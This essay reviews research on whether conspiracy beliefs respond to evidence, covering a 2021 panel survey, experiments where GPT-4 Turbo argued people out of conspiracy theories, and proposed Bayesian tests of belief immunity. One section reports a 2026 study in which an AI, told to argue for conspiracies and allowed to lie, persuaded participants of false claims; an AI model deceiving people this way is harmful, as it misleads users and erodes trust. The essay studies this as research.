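Williams, Ling and colleagues surveyed 498 Australians and New Zealanders every month from March to September 2021 to find out whether people give up conspiracy theories (*People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories—but not often*, 2024). Participants rated ten theories from 1 to 5, including claims that COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips and that drug companies have suppressed a cure for cancer. About two thirds of the participants were still taking part at the end.

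Beliefs hardly changed on average, although it was the second year of the pandemic and both countries still had occasional lockdowns. Differences between people accounted for 91% of the variation in overall scores, and changes in the same person over time accounted for the other 9%. For each theory, a few people became believers and about as many stopped believing. In Williams, Kerr and Marques (2024), *The surprising dynamics of conspiracy theory beliefs*, three of the researchers contrast these changes with the complaint that believers can dismiss any contrary evidence as part of the cover-up.

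The 91% figure overstates how stable believers' views were. For every theory, well over half the participants never agreed with it, and their steady answers contributed a lot to the overall stability. People who believed more also changed their scores more from month to month, so a study of believers alone would probably find less stability.

However, some of the apparent changes may not have been real. A participant who neither agreed nor disagreed with a theory in March but agreed somewhat in September counted as a convert, and people near that borderline may answer differently on different days. Such random changes would also produce similar numbers of converts and former believers.

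Williams and colleagues tried to separate real changes from random ones with a statistical model, and found very little real change. But the model counted a change as real only if it affected a person's answers about all ten theories. If a good argument persuaded someone to give up only the microchip theory, the model would treat that change as an error.

People can hold stable beliefs and still be open to evidence. The researchers did not give participants evidence or ask what they had read, so participants may have learned nothing new that would give them a reason to change their minds. The sceptics' answers were also stable, and nobody takes this as a sign that sceptics ignore evidence. A better test is to give believers strong evidence against their theory and see how they respond.

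### Conversations with an AI

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

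The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Even people with entrenched beliefs changed their ratings, and participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories the AI had not discussed. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false.

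The published data contained mistakes. In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for excluding participants, and an error in their code had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 believers, down from 2,190 in the original article. The effect was still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two separate experiments.

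A 20% reduction would take someone from 80 to 64 on the experiment's scale of 0 to 100. If we treat these ratings as probabilities, the odds that the theory is true fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1. Evidence that is 2.25 times as probable if the theory is false as if it is true should reduce the odds by this much. The change may still be too small. If the AI had presented five independent facts, each twice as probable if the theory was false as if it was true, the believer's confidence should have fallen from 80% to 11%.

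Participants may also have differed greatly in how much they changed. If a quarter of them fell from 80 to 16 and the rest didn't change, the average would still fall from 80 to 64. So the result shows that many believers respond to evidence, but it doesn't rule out that some don't.

Later experiments varied the conversations:

- *Just the Facts* compared eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and most of the changes made little difference to the effect.
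- *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested, with 955 people, whether the effect depends on knowing that the arguments come from an AI. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that it was similar when people thought they were talking to a human.
- *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* extended the method to theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. The experiment took place within days of the shooting, with 789 people.
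- Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found a reduction for theories that have circulated for centuries.

In any of these experiments, a believer could have dismissed the counterarguments by supposing that the AI's makers or sources were part of the plot. That excuse takes little effort, and on Gershman's account we would expect people who start with a strong belief to use it. Evidently many participants either did not use it or did not find it good enough to keep their belief at full strength.

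### When the AI argues for a conspiracy

People who change their minds after a conversation may be responding to good evidence or to a fluent, confident speaker. To tell which, researchers need to test whether the speaker can also persuade people of something false.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It persuaded people in both directions, and arguing against the theory had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards than people who heard the case against it.

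The two directions differed in some respects. Arguments against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes of mind than arguments for one. They also made participants' practice social media posts much more accurate, while arguments for a conspiracy had little effect on the posts. When the AI later corrected what it had said in favour of a conspiracy, the earlier effect reversed.

Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, which suggests that its persuasiveness depended heavily on false claims. One recent model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request to promote conspiracies.

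The participants had not necessarily reasoned badly. Someone who hears a series of specific claims from a usually reliable source, and can't check them, should become more confident in what the claims support. If the claims are lies, that person will end up further from the truth despite reasoning correctly. If the participants had known that the AI was instructed to argue for the theory, the conversation would have been weaker evidence, because the AI would have made a persuasive case whether or not the theory was true.

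So the 2024 result is good evidence that conspiracy belief is open to argument, but weaker evidence that believers can tell good arguments from bad ones. It also suggests another reason believers may seem closed to evidence. People who adopt a theory after hearing false claims from a source they trust may keep it for years without having to make excuses for it, if nobody answers those claims.

The 2024 experiments, however, recruited people who already believed a theory, while the 2026 ones recruited people who were unsure. Someone sure that the moon landing happened might be much harder to persuade that it was faked than someone who had never given it much thought.

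### Testing whether excuses make a belief immune

The conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs, which would hardly have happened if excuses generally made those beliefs immune to evidence. Some people could still hold the self-insulated beliefs Napolitano describes, but such beliefs can't be typical of the participants in these experiments.

They may be more common among people who did not take part. Most participants in this research came from online panels, and people who distrust universities may not sign up to answer a university's questions. The 2024 experiments could also have made beliefs easier to change, because participants had to state a particular theory and their evidence for it, which gave the AI something definite to refute. A vague suspicion that the authorities are lying would have given it much less to refute. Researchers could test this by asking a random half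 of the believers for a specific theory and the other half only for a general suspicion, then giving both groups the same evidence.

None of these experiments measured whether people's excuses were reasonable. For that, researchers would have to ask how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis before anyone saw it. Suppose that a participant is 80% sure that officials rigged an election. Before a recount, the participant thinks it certain to confirm the result if the election was fair, and 50% likely to do so if the election was rigged. The recount then confirms the result, and the researchers ask both questions again:

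| What the participant does | Chance of this recount if the election was rigged, when asked again | Confidence that it was rigged |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 50% | 67% |
| Adopts an excuse afterwards | 95% | 79% |
| Ignores the evidence | 50% | 80% |

The second and third participants end up almost equally confident, so measuring belief alone would not distinguish them. The second decided only after the recount that corrupt officials would nearly always have faked it. A participant who had thought so beforehand would have been right to lose very little confidence, as Poth and Dolega argue.

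The participants should then receive several more pieces of evidence, each from a different source. People who need a new excuse for each piece should lose confidence steadily. If some people's confidence stops falling after the first few pieces, and they predict that no later source will be reliable, they have found one excuse that covers everything. If some people's answers never changed, whatever the source, that would be the first good evidence of the immunity that critics describe.

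Sceptics should take the same test, with evidence that supports a conspiracy, because they may make just as many excuses for the authorities. The best material would be obscure historical cases since settled by archival evidence, some real plots and some not. Researchers would then know who ended up closer to the truth, as well as who changed their minds.
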